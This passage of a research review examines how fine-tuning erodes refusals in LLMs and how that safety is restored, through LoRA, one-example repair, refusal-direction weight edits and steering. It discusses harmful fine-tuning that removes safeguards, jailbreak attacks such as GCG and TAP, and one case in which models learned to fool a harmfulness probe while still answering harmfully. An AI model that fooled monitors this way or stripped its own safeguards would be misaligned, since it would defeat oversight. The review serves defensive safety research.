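The same 100 examples had almost no effect when Guo and colleagues trained with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. They also tried ASAM, a training method designed to find weights where small changes make little difference. If sharpness causes the collapse, ASAM should prevent it. The table shows the results for Llama as released, which began with an ASR of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%.

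| Method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

ASAM helped Llama only a little, but it roughly halved Qwen's attack success rate after 100 examples, from 63.6% to 32.7%. LoRA worked far better on both models, even though it restricts how the weights can change and doesn't aim for a flat loss. The size or shape of the update may therefore matter more than the sharpness of the loss.

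Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages. In the first, a few sharp updates break the routing, and LoRA and ASAM can limit this. In the second, small changes accumulate over thousands of examples until the model loses much of what it had learned, and neither method prevents that.

The LoRA results support a gradual second stage but not the claim about forgetting. Llama's refusals eroded slowly, and after 5,000 examples it answered 45% of harmful requests but had lost only about three points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, a model loses its refusals almost at once and then loses much else. If any of these models has actually lost its safety training, the fully fine-tuned ones are the most likely. A high attack success rate alone won't identify them, because it was slightly higher after 100 examples than after 5,000.

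### Safety training added late

How well safety holds up may also depend on how the model acquired it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that complied with harmful requests because the researchers had removed its refusal direction. To make it safer, they used a probe that scored the model's activations for harmfulness as it wrote an answer, and trained the model to shift those activations toward the harmless side. They kept refitting the probe because otherwise the model learned to produce activations that scored as harmless while still giving harmful answers.

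Next they fine-tuned four of the resulting models on 400 harmless conversations, using LoRA and three random seeds. They scored answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. The score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's safety training, rose from 0.11 to 0.12 after fine-tuning on the same data.

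The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the new safety behavior was a small update to a model that complied, and that further training overrode it. The probe-trained models also hardly ever refused outright. Asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish", and others often produced broken text. Ordinary helpful conversations teach a model to answer the question it was asked. This directly opposes such responses, but doesn't oppose refusing in the same way.

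The choice of harmless data probably also contributed to the ordinary Llama's good result. The conversations came from Magpie, a dataset generated by safety-trained chat models, so they may have suited Llama's style. By contrast, in Cao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA training on instruction data such as Alpaca made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 34 to 59% of harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues' models show a weaker version of the same pattern. After LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, the released Llama had an ASR of 2.4%, compared with 24.5% for the version trained on 256 extra refusals and 11.0% for the one trained on 10,000, even though both of those versions started at 0%. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, training on 10,000 extra refusals had raised the share that Llama handled safely from 44.8% to 90.5%. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered it to 47.0%,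 close to its original level. Qwen's LoRA results don't show this pattern, so the pattern isn't general.

The recovery experiments provide limited evidence about commercial models. Guo and colleagues report the apology test and detailed results after recovery only for the two Llama versions with extra refusals. Both had recently been trained to answer harmful requests with explicit refusals, which is what the test required.

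## Fine-tuned models repaired with a single safety example

Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did so with one in *Safety at One Shot*. They took models that fine-tuning had made unsafe and trained them on the question "How can I bypass system security checks?", paired with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." After ten passes over this example, or ten weight updates, a Llama model that had answered 95.5% of harmful requests answered none.

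They fine-tuned three open models in several ways that weakened their safety behavior, then repaired each with one safety example. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair, on the 330 harmful requests from Qi, Zeng and colleagues.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
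| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
| Obedient identity | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Dialogue summaries (harmless) | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

The repair of GPT-4.1 used ten safety examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. Harmful fine-tuning had raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 96.4%, and the repair returned it to 0%. The repair took a minute or two of computing time and preserved skills learned in fine-tuning. For example, a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics scored 84.9% both before and after the repair.

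### Choosing the example

Zhang, He and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama-2-7b-Chat write a refusal to each. They then searched for the example that would best repair a fine-tuned model without damaging what it had learned. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, the search minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harm}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})}\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})}\big).$$

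Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^*$ is the fine-tuned model, and $\theta(\mathbf{w})$ is the fine-tuned model after training on the selection $\mathbf{w}$. The repaired model should respond to harmful requests as the original model does, and to prompts from its new task as the fine-tuned model does.

The choice of example matters less than this search suggests. In a Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, training on a refusal to a question about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, and training on a refusal to "How can I cause damage?" lowered it to 0.3%. The least effective example, about malware, still lowered it to 16.4%. Training on a refusal in one category of harm therefore makes the model refuse in others too, though unevenly.

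In one successful example, the user says "Tell me something bad", and the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. Training on this exchange brought ASR to 0% in both Llama models and in GPT-4.1. The reply isn't a proper refusal, since it doesn't mention harm or give a reason for declining, so it can hardly have taught the models what to refuse. They must already have been able to recognize harmful requests, but the probe experiments showed that this ability can come from pretraining.

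### A gradient with few directions

To explain why one example is enough, Zhang, He and colleagues examined its gradient $\mathbf{g}$. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\mathbf{g}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

Each piece has an input direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, an output direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. If a few pieces account for nearly all of the total $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, the gradient is low-rank. The 20 strongest pieces accounted for 86% of that total in Llama 2 and 95% in Qwen. The single example's gradient also overlapped heavily with the average gradient of all 256 examples (0.85 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap), so training on one refusal pushes the weights in much the same directions as training on hundreds.

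They also repaired models by adding the 20 strongest pieces directly to the weights, scaled by a coefficient. With a coefficient below about 0.8 the correction was too weak, and above 1.2 the model began to refuse ordinary requests.

According to Zhang, He and colleagues, the main directions of the safety gradient are nearly opposite to those of the harmful gradient, so a safety update cancels a harmful one. They don't report the angle, but some opposition is unavoidable. Suppose a model can begin its answer only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and let $p$ be the probability of "Sorry". Training on a refusal pushes the scores of the two words by $(1-p,\,-(1-p))$, and training on a harmful answer pushes them by $(-p,\,p)$. These directions are exactly opposite regardless of the model's earlier training. The push toward refusing also grows as the probability of refusing falls, reaching a size of 0.95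 for each word at $p=0.05$.

The gradient's low rank is also partly a result of the example's short length. Each token adds a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, so the gradient from a 40-token example has rank at most 40, whatever the example's content. Zhang, He and colleagues give no comparable figures for harmless examples.

Their analysis also includes a theorem about speed. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the loss at the start of the repair and the lowest possible loss. If the loss curves in only about $r$ directions, and if it has no flat regions where training could stall, the gap shrinks to $\varepsilon$ within

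$$C\,r\,\log\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $C$ depends on the shape of the loss. The number of weights doesn't appear, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the theorem concerns only the loss on the safety example. It limits how long a model takes to learn that one answer, and doesn't show that the model will refuse anything else.

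The gradient analysis makes the fast repair less surprising, but it would apply equally to a model learning to refuse for the first time. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured gradients in the output layer of Llama-3-8B for different answers to harmful requests. The gradient had a length of 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 54.4 for a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, but only 7.3 for answers written for each request. A short stock refusal produces a large gradient mainly because it is a fixed string that the model wouldn't otherwise produce.

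Training on a short refusal also changes the first words of an answer, where safety training had the most effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the word probabilities of the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 as they answered harmful requests. The KL divergence between them was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and fell to about 0.5 later. An example that changes the first few words can therefore reproduce much of the visible effect of safety training.

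### Safer than before

All three models in the table ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning. If the safety example had only reactivated Mistral's old safety behavior, the model's ASR should have returned to 23.6%. It fell to 16.4%, so at least some of the improvement must come from new safety behavior.

A sample answer also supports this. When asked how to make a pipe bomb, the original Llama model explained that this was illegal and extremely dangerous. The repaired model refused in one sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", almost the last words of the repair example. It had learned that example's style, although it adapted the refusal to the request.

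But the models ended at different levels, whichever way Zhang, He and colleagues had broken them: Llama between 0 and 0.3%, Qwen between 9.1 and 11.6%, and Mistral between 15.5 and 22.8%. Each range is close to where that model started, which is the paper's best evidence that something specific to the original models survived fine-tuning. If the safety example had only taught the models to refuse, there would be no obvious reason for Mistral to stop near its old level.

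Another possible reason is that Mistral may not recognize some of the test requests as harmful, such as those for personal financial advice. In that case, neither its original training nor the new example would make it refuse them. Training the *original* Mistral model on the same example would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhang, He and colleagues didn't try this. If the original model's ASR also fell to about 16%, the repaired model would have reached the level that the example produces in an intact model.

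### Models that were never taught to refuse

The decisive control is a model that can follow instructions but has never had safety training. To measure how much faster a fine-tuned model relearns safety behavior than this control learns it, it would be better to count training updates than examples, since no repair can use fewer than one example.

Zhang, He and colleagues didn't include such a model, and studies that teach pretrained models to refuse have used far more than one example. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added 500 or 2,000 safety examples to ordinary instruction data. This made the models safer but led them to refuse some harmless requests. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) mixed 100 to 500 refusals into 1,000 responses.

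Some results suggest that pretrained models need many examples to learn to refuse. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained three of these models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with fixed refusals. The models still gave harmful answers to between 24% and 49% of the requests in AdvBench. It would be unfair to compare this with the single example that repaired Llama, which would give savings above 0.99, because these models also saw nine examples of answering the user for every refusal, and the one-example repair included none.

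*SafeEvo* trained the pretrained Llama-3-8B only on refusals, from a collection of 4,948 harmful requests. After 16 passes, the attack success rate on AdvBench had fallen from 52.9% to 12.5%. Training a small random selection of the weights on the same refusals lowered the rate to 3.3%, so a lack of examples can't be why the first run stopped at 12.5%. Neither experiment shows how few examples would be enough.

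Other results suggest that very few safety examples would be enough. Earlier experiments had shown that pretrained models rarely give harmful answers when given the start of a refusal to continue. An opening that isn't a refusal can have the same effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested a pretrained Olmo model with two versions of the opening "Okay", one of which put a line break before the word. Without any further training, the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one version and 0.2% with the other. The safer version also made its refusals more selective, closer to those of Olmo's chat models. If a line break can change the model's behavior this much, one training example that changes how answers begin might do so too.

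If a model quickly learns to refuse harmful requests, including new ones, that doesn't by itself show that its safety behavior was only suppressed, because a model can learn an entirely new response just as fast. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, and within about 100 steps it did so almost perfectly, even on requests it hadn't seen. It learned just as quickly to answer them with an unrelated sentence, which it couldn't have learned in safety training.

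The Mistral chat model in the table, v0.3, is close to the missing control because it may have had little safety training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues describe an earlier version, v0.1, as having had no explicit safety training, and v0.3 answered 23.6% of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned. When Zhang, He and colleagues repaired v0.3, one safety example still lowered the fine-tuned model's ASR by 82 points. If there was little safety training to reactivate, most of that drop had another cause.

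### Refusal circuits from pretraining

*SafeEvo* found a group of neurons that a single safety example might activate. It gave each MLP neuron in a model an on-off switch and left the weights unchanged. It then trained the switches so that the selected neurons would produce refusals by themselves and the remaining neurons would produce harmful answers. The search used 100 harmful requests and stopped after 50 updates. The selected neurons, called a refusal circuit, held less than 1% of the parameters.

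In the pretrained Llama-3-8B, switching off this circuit reduced refusals from 55% to zero and raised ASR from 48% to 91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left ASR at 49%. This is good causal evidence that the pretrained model's refusals depend on these neurons. In a separate test with only the circuit switched on, the model refused every harmful request. That is weaker evidence, because the search had trained the circuit to refuse, and a model with more than 99% of its MLP neurons switched off may not be able to do much else.

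Independent searches of the same model found different circuits, with an average overlap of only 26%, so a pretrained model seems to have many ways to produce a refusal. Fine-tuning would have to disrupt all of them to make refusal hard to relearn.

Safety training appears to build on these circuits. *SafeEvo* trained Llama on refusals, updating only the weights in its circuit, and reached an average ASR of 5.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead gave an ASR of 20.3%. A one-example repair could strengthen the circuit's neurons in an eroded model, even if fine-tuning had removed everything the developer's safety training added.

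On this evidence, a model without safety training would probably need more than one example to match the repaired Llama's 0%, but perhaps not many more. The one-example repair shows that eroded models keep the capacity to refuse, but not that this capacity came from safety training.

### When one example was not enough

Zhang, He and colleagues report that the repair works equally well no matter how many harmful examples damaged the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, got a very different result when they compared the repair with their own method. They fine-tuned all the weights for five passes and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers before and after the one-example repair.

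| Harmful fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples (ShadowAlignment) | 82% → 0% | 97% → 64% |
| 500 examples (PureBad) | 90% → 33% | 95% → 47% |
| 1,000 examples (SafeRLHF) | 89% → 87% | 98% → 98% |

The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so size may not be the cause. But results also disagree when the amounts of data match. After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and 500 harmful examples, Zhang, He and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Li and colleagues used the same model and amounts, but still counted 67% of answers as unsafe after the repair. The two studies used different harmful data and test requests, and Li and colleagues may have tuned the rival method less carefully than their own.

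Longer fine-tuning also made the repair less effective. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the 100 examples for 30 passes instead of five, the share of safe answers after the repair dropped from 36% to 23%. Heavier training could be starting to remove the safety behavior rather than only suppress it, or it could be making the model so likely to comply that ten small updates can't reverse the change. A learning curve would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the models recover after 20 or 50 updates or need as many as a model without safety training.

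### Harmless requests

The main tests of the one-example repair provide little evidence about whether it makes models refuse harmless requests. The repaired models kept their scores in mathematics, database queries and general knowledge, but models are unlikely to refuse an arithmetic problem anyway. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, but Zhang, He and colleagues don't report one for the repaired models. In the experiment with the scaled correction, the model began to refuse ordinary requests when the correction was only slightly stronger than the repair required, which gives some reason for concern.

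Teaching a model refusal from scratch makes it refuse more harmless requests. In *SafeEvo*, ordinary refusal training raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama refused from 0.8% to 18.8%. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) therefore scores repairs separately on harmful and harmless requests.

### How long a repair lasts

Zhang, He and colleagues didn't test whether their repair would survive further fine-tuning. Experiments by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues suggest that stock refusals, the kind of example used in the repair, are a poor choice if the model will be fine-tuned again. The second group argues that models learn and lose such refusals easily because the refusals are unlikely under the model's normal use of language and hardly depend on the request.

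As an alternative, they asked a chat model to analyze each request and used the longer answers, which explain why that request is harmful. They first had to make the Llama and Qwen chat models less prone to stock refusals, using 100 harmful examples and projecting out the refusal direction. The share of Llama's answers that began with a standard refusal phrase fell from 93.9% to 0.2%.

They fine-tuned pretrained models on either kind of answer and then on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after the second step.

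| Pretrained model | Fixed refusals | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models trained on explanations ended up safer, but partly because they had started out safer. The increase in harmful answers was clearly smaller only for Llama, and for Qwen it was slightly larger. When the Llama models were trained on school mathematics instead, refusals fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model that had learned fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the one that had learned explanations. Explanations didn't make the model noticeably more reluctant to help, since both versions refused 9–10% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

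Length may account for some of the advantage. The explanations for Llama averaged 117 words, so each one gave the model far more text to learn from than a stock refusal. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also found that answers to which the pretrained model assigned higher probability tended to last longer, but the correlation across all their experiments was weak, at 0.28.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which repeatedly misaligned and realigned models over several rounds, also found that the choice of training data affected how well realignment worked.

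Further fine-tuning could also help show what the one-example repair restored. Researchers could train the original and repaired models on the same harmless data and compare how quickly they stop refusing. Both should stop at about the same rate if the example reactivated the old safety behavior, but the repaired model should stop much sooner if the example only added a new stock refusal.

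## Medical, legal and financial models repaired with the original model's refusal direction

Training on even one safety example can create refusals as well as reactivate them. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* by repairing models without training. Their method, SPECTRA, writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. A Gemma model fine-tuned on financial data answered 21 of 100 harmful requests before the edit and none after it.

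They repaired five public models: versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat for medicine, law and finance, and versions of Gemma-2-9B for medicine and finance.

### Writing the direction into the weights

In every layer, the attention block and the MLP block each end in a weight matrix $W$, whose output the model adds to its activations. SPECTRA edits these matrices in one layer.

In the first step, Chhabra and colleagues run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, collect the outputs of $W$, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of them. They then multiply $W$ by a projection $\Pi$, which keeps the part of an output that lies in those directions and deletes the rest. This gives $\tilde W = \Pi W$.

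The second step adds the original model's refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top}\tilde W$$

If the matrix used to produce the output $\mathbf{h}$, it now produces

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{r}^{\top}\Pi\,\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{r}.$$

The size of the push toward refusal depends on how much of the refusal direction the output already contains, counting only the part that $\Pi$ keeps.

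Suppose that each output has two numbers, that $\mathbf{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, and that $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose also that harmful requests mostly produce a large first number, so $\Pi$ keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. A harmful request with the output $(10, 1)$ then gets a push of $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 3$ along the refusal direction, and a harmless one with the output $(1, 10)$ gets a push of $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.3$. Without the projection, the harmless request would get a larger push (4.3) than the harmful one (3.4).

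In the real models, the projection can't be this selective. For the Llama models it kept between half and three quarters of the 4,096 dimensions, so much of a typical harmless output probably passes through it. Much of the selectivity must come from the refusal direction, since it is defined as the direction in which harmful and harmless requests differ.

The formula also implies that SPECTRA only amplifies the component an output already has along $\mathbf{r}$. If that component is zero, the edit does nothing, and if it points away from refusal, the edit pushes the output further away. The formula as written does not normalize $\mathbf{r}$, so even a small $\alpha$ can have a large effect. If $\mathbf{r}$ had length 10, $\alpha = 0.01$ would double the component. Chhabra and colleagues used that value of $\alpha$ for both Gemma models, and only on the attention matrix.

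### Results for the five models

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the edit. The first column uses 100 harmful requests from AdvBench with no attack added, and the next four each use a different attack. One attack changes how the model picks its next word. GCG appends a string of characters optimized against the model's weights, and the researchers ran a new optimization for each repaired model. GPTFuzz and TAP have no access to the weights and search for wordings that get past refusals. The last column uses harmful requests from the model's own field.

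| Model | Plain | Decoding | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medicine | 0% → 0% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 31% → 6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama, law | 0% → 0% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 66% → 43% | 15.0% → 13.0% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama, finance | 0% → 0% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 62% → 47% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma, medicine | 1% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 36% → 0% | 68.6% → 7.0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
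| Gemma, finance | 21% → 0% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 66% → 1% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

All three Llama models refused every plain AdvBench request before the repair. They improved on jailbreak attacks and on harmful requests from their own fields, but Chhabra and colleagues don't report how the original Llama did on either. The repair may therefore have made the medical Llama safer than it was before fine-tuning, rather than restoring safety it had lost. The financial Llama barely improved outside the GCG and TAP tests. It answered 12 of 142 harmful financial requests before the repair and 10 after.

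The financial Gemma is the best evidence of a repair. WiroAI, its developer, had used LoRA to train it on more than 500,000 finance instructions, according to Featherless AI's *WiroAI-Finance-Gemma-9B* (2025). It answered 21% of plain harmful requests, against 1% for the medical Gemma, so fine-tuning probably caused most of those answers. It also answered 102 of the 142 harmful finance requests, and the edit reduced this to 10. Chhabra and colleagues give no results for the original Gemma either, so we don't know how many of the 102 it would have answered. They also tuned $\alpha$ and the size of the projection for each model and don't mention using separate requests for tuning and testing, so the figures may somewhat overstate the edit's effect.

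The models lost little skill after the edit. Scores on medical questions didn't change, and scores in law and finance rose or fell by about three points or less. On general tests, the financial Gemma lost the most, with its average over five benchmarks falling from 70 to 68. Scores on a test of long conversations moved up and down by as much as 16 points, but they were so low to begin with that this may be noise.

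The repair hardly increased false refusals. On 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, the refusal rate changed by amounts ranging from a 0.8-point drop in the legal Llama model to a 1.3-point rise in the financial Gemma model. However, this is an easy test because few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous.

### Why the original direction worked better

The fine-tuned model has its own refusal direction, which would be simpler to use than the original model's. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two directions in the medical Llama. They left out the projection so that the edits differed only in direction and layer. The original model's direction came from layer 14 and the fine-tuned model's from layer 13. Against the unedited model, the GCG attack succeeded on 31% of requests.

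| Direction written into the weights | GCG success, layer 13 | GCG success, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's | 4% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 25% | 27% |
| Difference between the two | 4% | 18% |

They chose the original direction at layer 13. Using the difference between the directions worked equally well against GCG but raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 0% to 3%. Oddly, moving the same edit by one layer changed the result from 4% to 20%. Testing an edit with a random direction would have helped to show how much of the gain depends on refusal.

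When the fine-tuned model reads a harmful request, its layer 13 writes about a quarter less along each direction than the original model's does. Almost none of this drop comes from changes to the layer's own weights. The layer receives weaker input from earlier layers, so the edit compensates for damage in those layers.

The original model's refusal direction is more selective, which can explain why it works better than the fine-tuned model's direction. At the last token before the answer, the push along the original direction was much stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while the push along the fine-tuned model's direction was only slightly stronger. Both directions had weakened by about the same amount, so the weakening can't explain the difference.

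However, the comparison is flawed because the standard selection procedure picked the original model's direction at the last token and the fine-tuned model's direction four tokens earlier, where neither direction was selective. The fine-tuned model's direction may have failed because it came from the wrong place in the prompt. Extracting a direction from the fine-tuned model at the last token and writing it into the weights would settle whether the original model provides anything that the fine-tuned model lacks.

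About three quarters of the signal remained in the medical Llama, and later layers still turned a stronger signal into refusals. These results are more informative about retention, and they are good evidence that it was partial in this model, which still refused all 100 plain requests. The same measurements on the financial Gemma would be more informative about a model that had actually lost refusals, but Chhabra and colleagues made them only on the medical Llama.

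### Steering while the model runs

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations each time the model runs, instead of editing the weights. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with models that had lost far more of their safety behavior than the Llama models above. They found the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) in the original model that best distinguished a set of safe answers from unsafe ones, selecting 24 heads for Llama-3-8B. For each head, they computed the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe answers, then added that difference to the same head in the fine-tuned model at every step of its answer.

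The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, counted by stock refusal phrases, without and with steering.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-Large-2 (123B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 49.2% → 0.2% | 44.8% → 3.3% | 80.8% → 16.9% |
| Obedient identity | 38.5% → 5.2% | 9.4% → 1.7% | 82.5% → 10.0% |
| Alpaca | 42.9% → 0.2% | 20.8% → 1.2% | 19.2% → 1.8% |

Even after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, steering lowered the rate of harmful responses from 62.3% to 3.5%. The share of 500 Alpaca prompts that got a normal response fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

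Other kinds of steering have had severe side effects. When Chhabra and colleagues simply added the refusal direction to the activations of their five models, false refusals rose by 94 percentage points on average, which made the models useless. CAST, a method meant to steer only when a prompt meets a set condition, still raised them by 62 points. This suggests that most harmless prompts also met the condition, and perhaps that the researchers didn't tune this rival method as carefully as their own.

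Permanent edits can also be indiscriminate. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, change every matrix that writes to the activations:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{s}}\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ is the model's own refusal direction, scaled to length one, and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The push is therefore proportional to the average of the numbers in the output, which has no obvious connection to harm. In the example above, the harmful output $(10, 1)$ and the harmless output $(1, 10)$ both average 5.5, so both get the same push. Across Chhabra and colleagues' five models, this method raised false refusals by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 for SPECTRA. But when Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it to the original Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model complied with slightly more harmless requests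 than before, so the side effects depend on the model and settings as well as the formula.

### How far the direction drifts

The repairs that reuse the original model's refusal direction all assume that it still represents refusal in the fine-tuned model. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how far this direction turns during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models for ten passes over reasoning problems and general conversations, extracted the refusal direction again at several points, and compared it with the starting direction.

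The refusal direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. In the Llama models, the drift grew with layer depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but still strong near the output.

To see whether drift contributes to the loss of safety, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l,\,j}\big|\,z_{t}^{(l)}(j) - z_{0}^{(l)}(j)\,\big|$$

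Here $z_t^{(l)}(j)$ is how far the activation for token $j$ in layer $l$ extends along the original refusal direction at training step $t$, and $z_0^{(l)}(j)$ is its value before training. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1 or 0.2, the direction drifted less, and the models stayed safer and learned their task just as well. With a $\lambda$ of 1 or 2, they were even safer but learned less. This is evidence that drift helps cause the loss of safety, although a penalty on the activations limits other changes too.

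*RefusalGuard* tracked several refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B during training on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the original directions less and less, and the directions extracted from the fine-tuned model rotated away from the original ones. Both changes closely followed the rise in attack success rate (ASR).

A training method that penalized changes along those directions kept the attack success rate on AdvBench at 0.9%, compared with 70.5% after ordinary LoRA training on the same examples. The penalized model scored 67% on school mathematics, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. It may have stayed safe partly because the penalty kept it from learning the harmful examples. That is the method's purpose, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what ordinary training destroys.

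Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning left safety-related activations nearly unchanged, which seems to contradict these findings, but the two groups measured activations at different points. Zhu and colleagues' closest measurements come from a single attention head, the most effective one, as the model processed finished safe or unsafe answers. Du and colleagues measured activations at the end of the request, before the model had written anything. A model can still distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones after the signal that should lead it to write a safe answer has shifted.

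The original refusal direction can also still work after drift. An extracted direction describes what the earlier layers produce, while steering tests how the later layers respond. In the medical Llama, the selection procedure found the direction at a different layer and token after fine-tuning, but steering with the original direction still strengthened refusals. The later layers evidently still responded to the original signal, even though the earlier layers had begun to produce it differently. In some other models, refusals don't follow the direction at all.

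### Reactivation or imposition

If adding the original model's refusal direction makes a fine-tuned model refuse again, the old refusal mechanism may still be there and need only a stronger signal, or the direction may be able to make almost any language model refuse. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a control that distinguishes between these explanations. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, on finance, medicine and mathematics. They then steered the resulting models with directions from Llama-2-7b-Chat, but only when a model's own activations indicated that a request was harmful.

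| Field | ASR without steering | ASR with steering | Task accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 38.4% | 0.0% | 92.9%, 92.9% |
| Medicine | 31.6% | 0.0% | 42.7%, 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 36.8% | 0.0% | 39.0%, 39.0% |

Steering eliminated every harmful answer even though the models had no safety training to reactivate. They may have learned a few refusals from the chatbot conversations in their training data, but they clearly didn't refuse often. Adding 100 safe answers to the same models' training data worked almost as well, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 0.7%.

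When the original model's refusal direction restores refusals in a fine-tuned model, this shows only that the model can still recognize harmful requests and refuse when steered along that direction. These models could do both without any safety training, so the restored refusals alone don't show that the safety training survived.

The direction doesn't have to come from a related model. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) took directions from Llama-3.1-8B and used a linear map fitted on 100 prompts to translate them into the activations of models from other families. A Qwen coding model's share of insecure code fell from 18% to 14%, and a Mistral mathematics model's share of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%. These gains are small, but they can't come from restoring a mechanism that Llama and the other model once shared.

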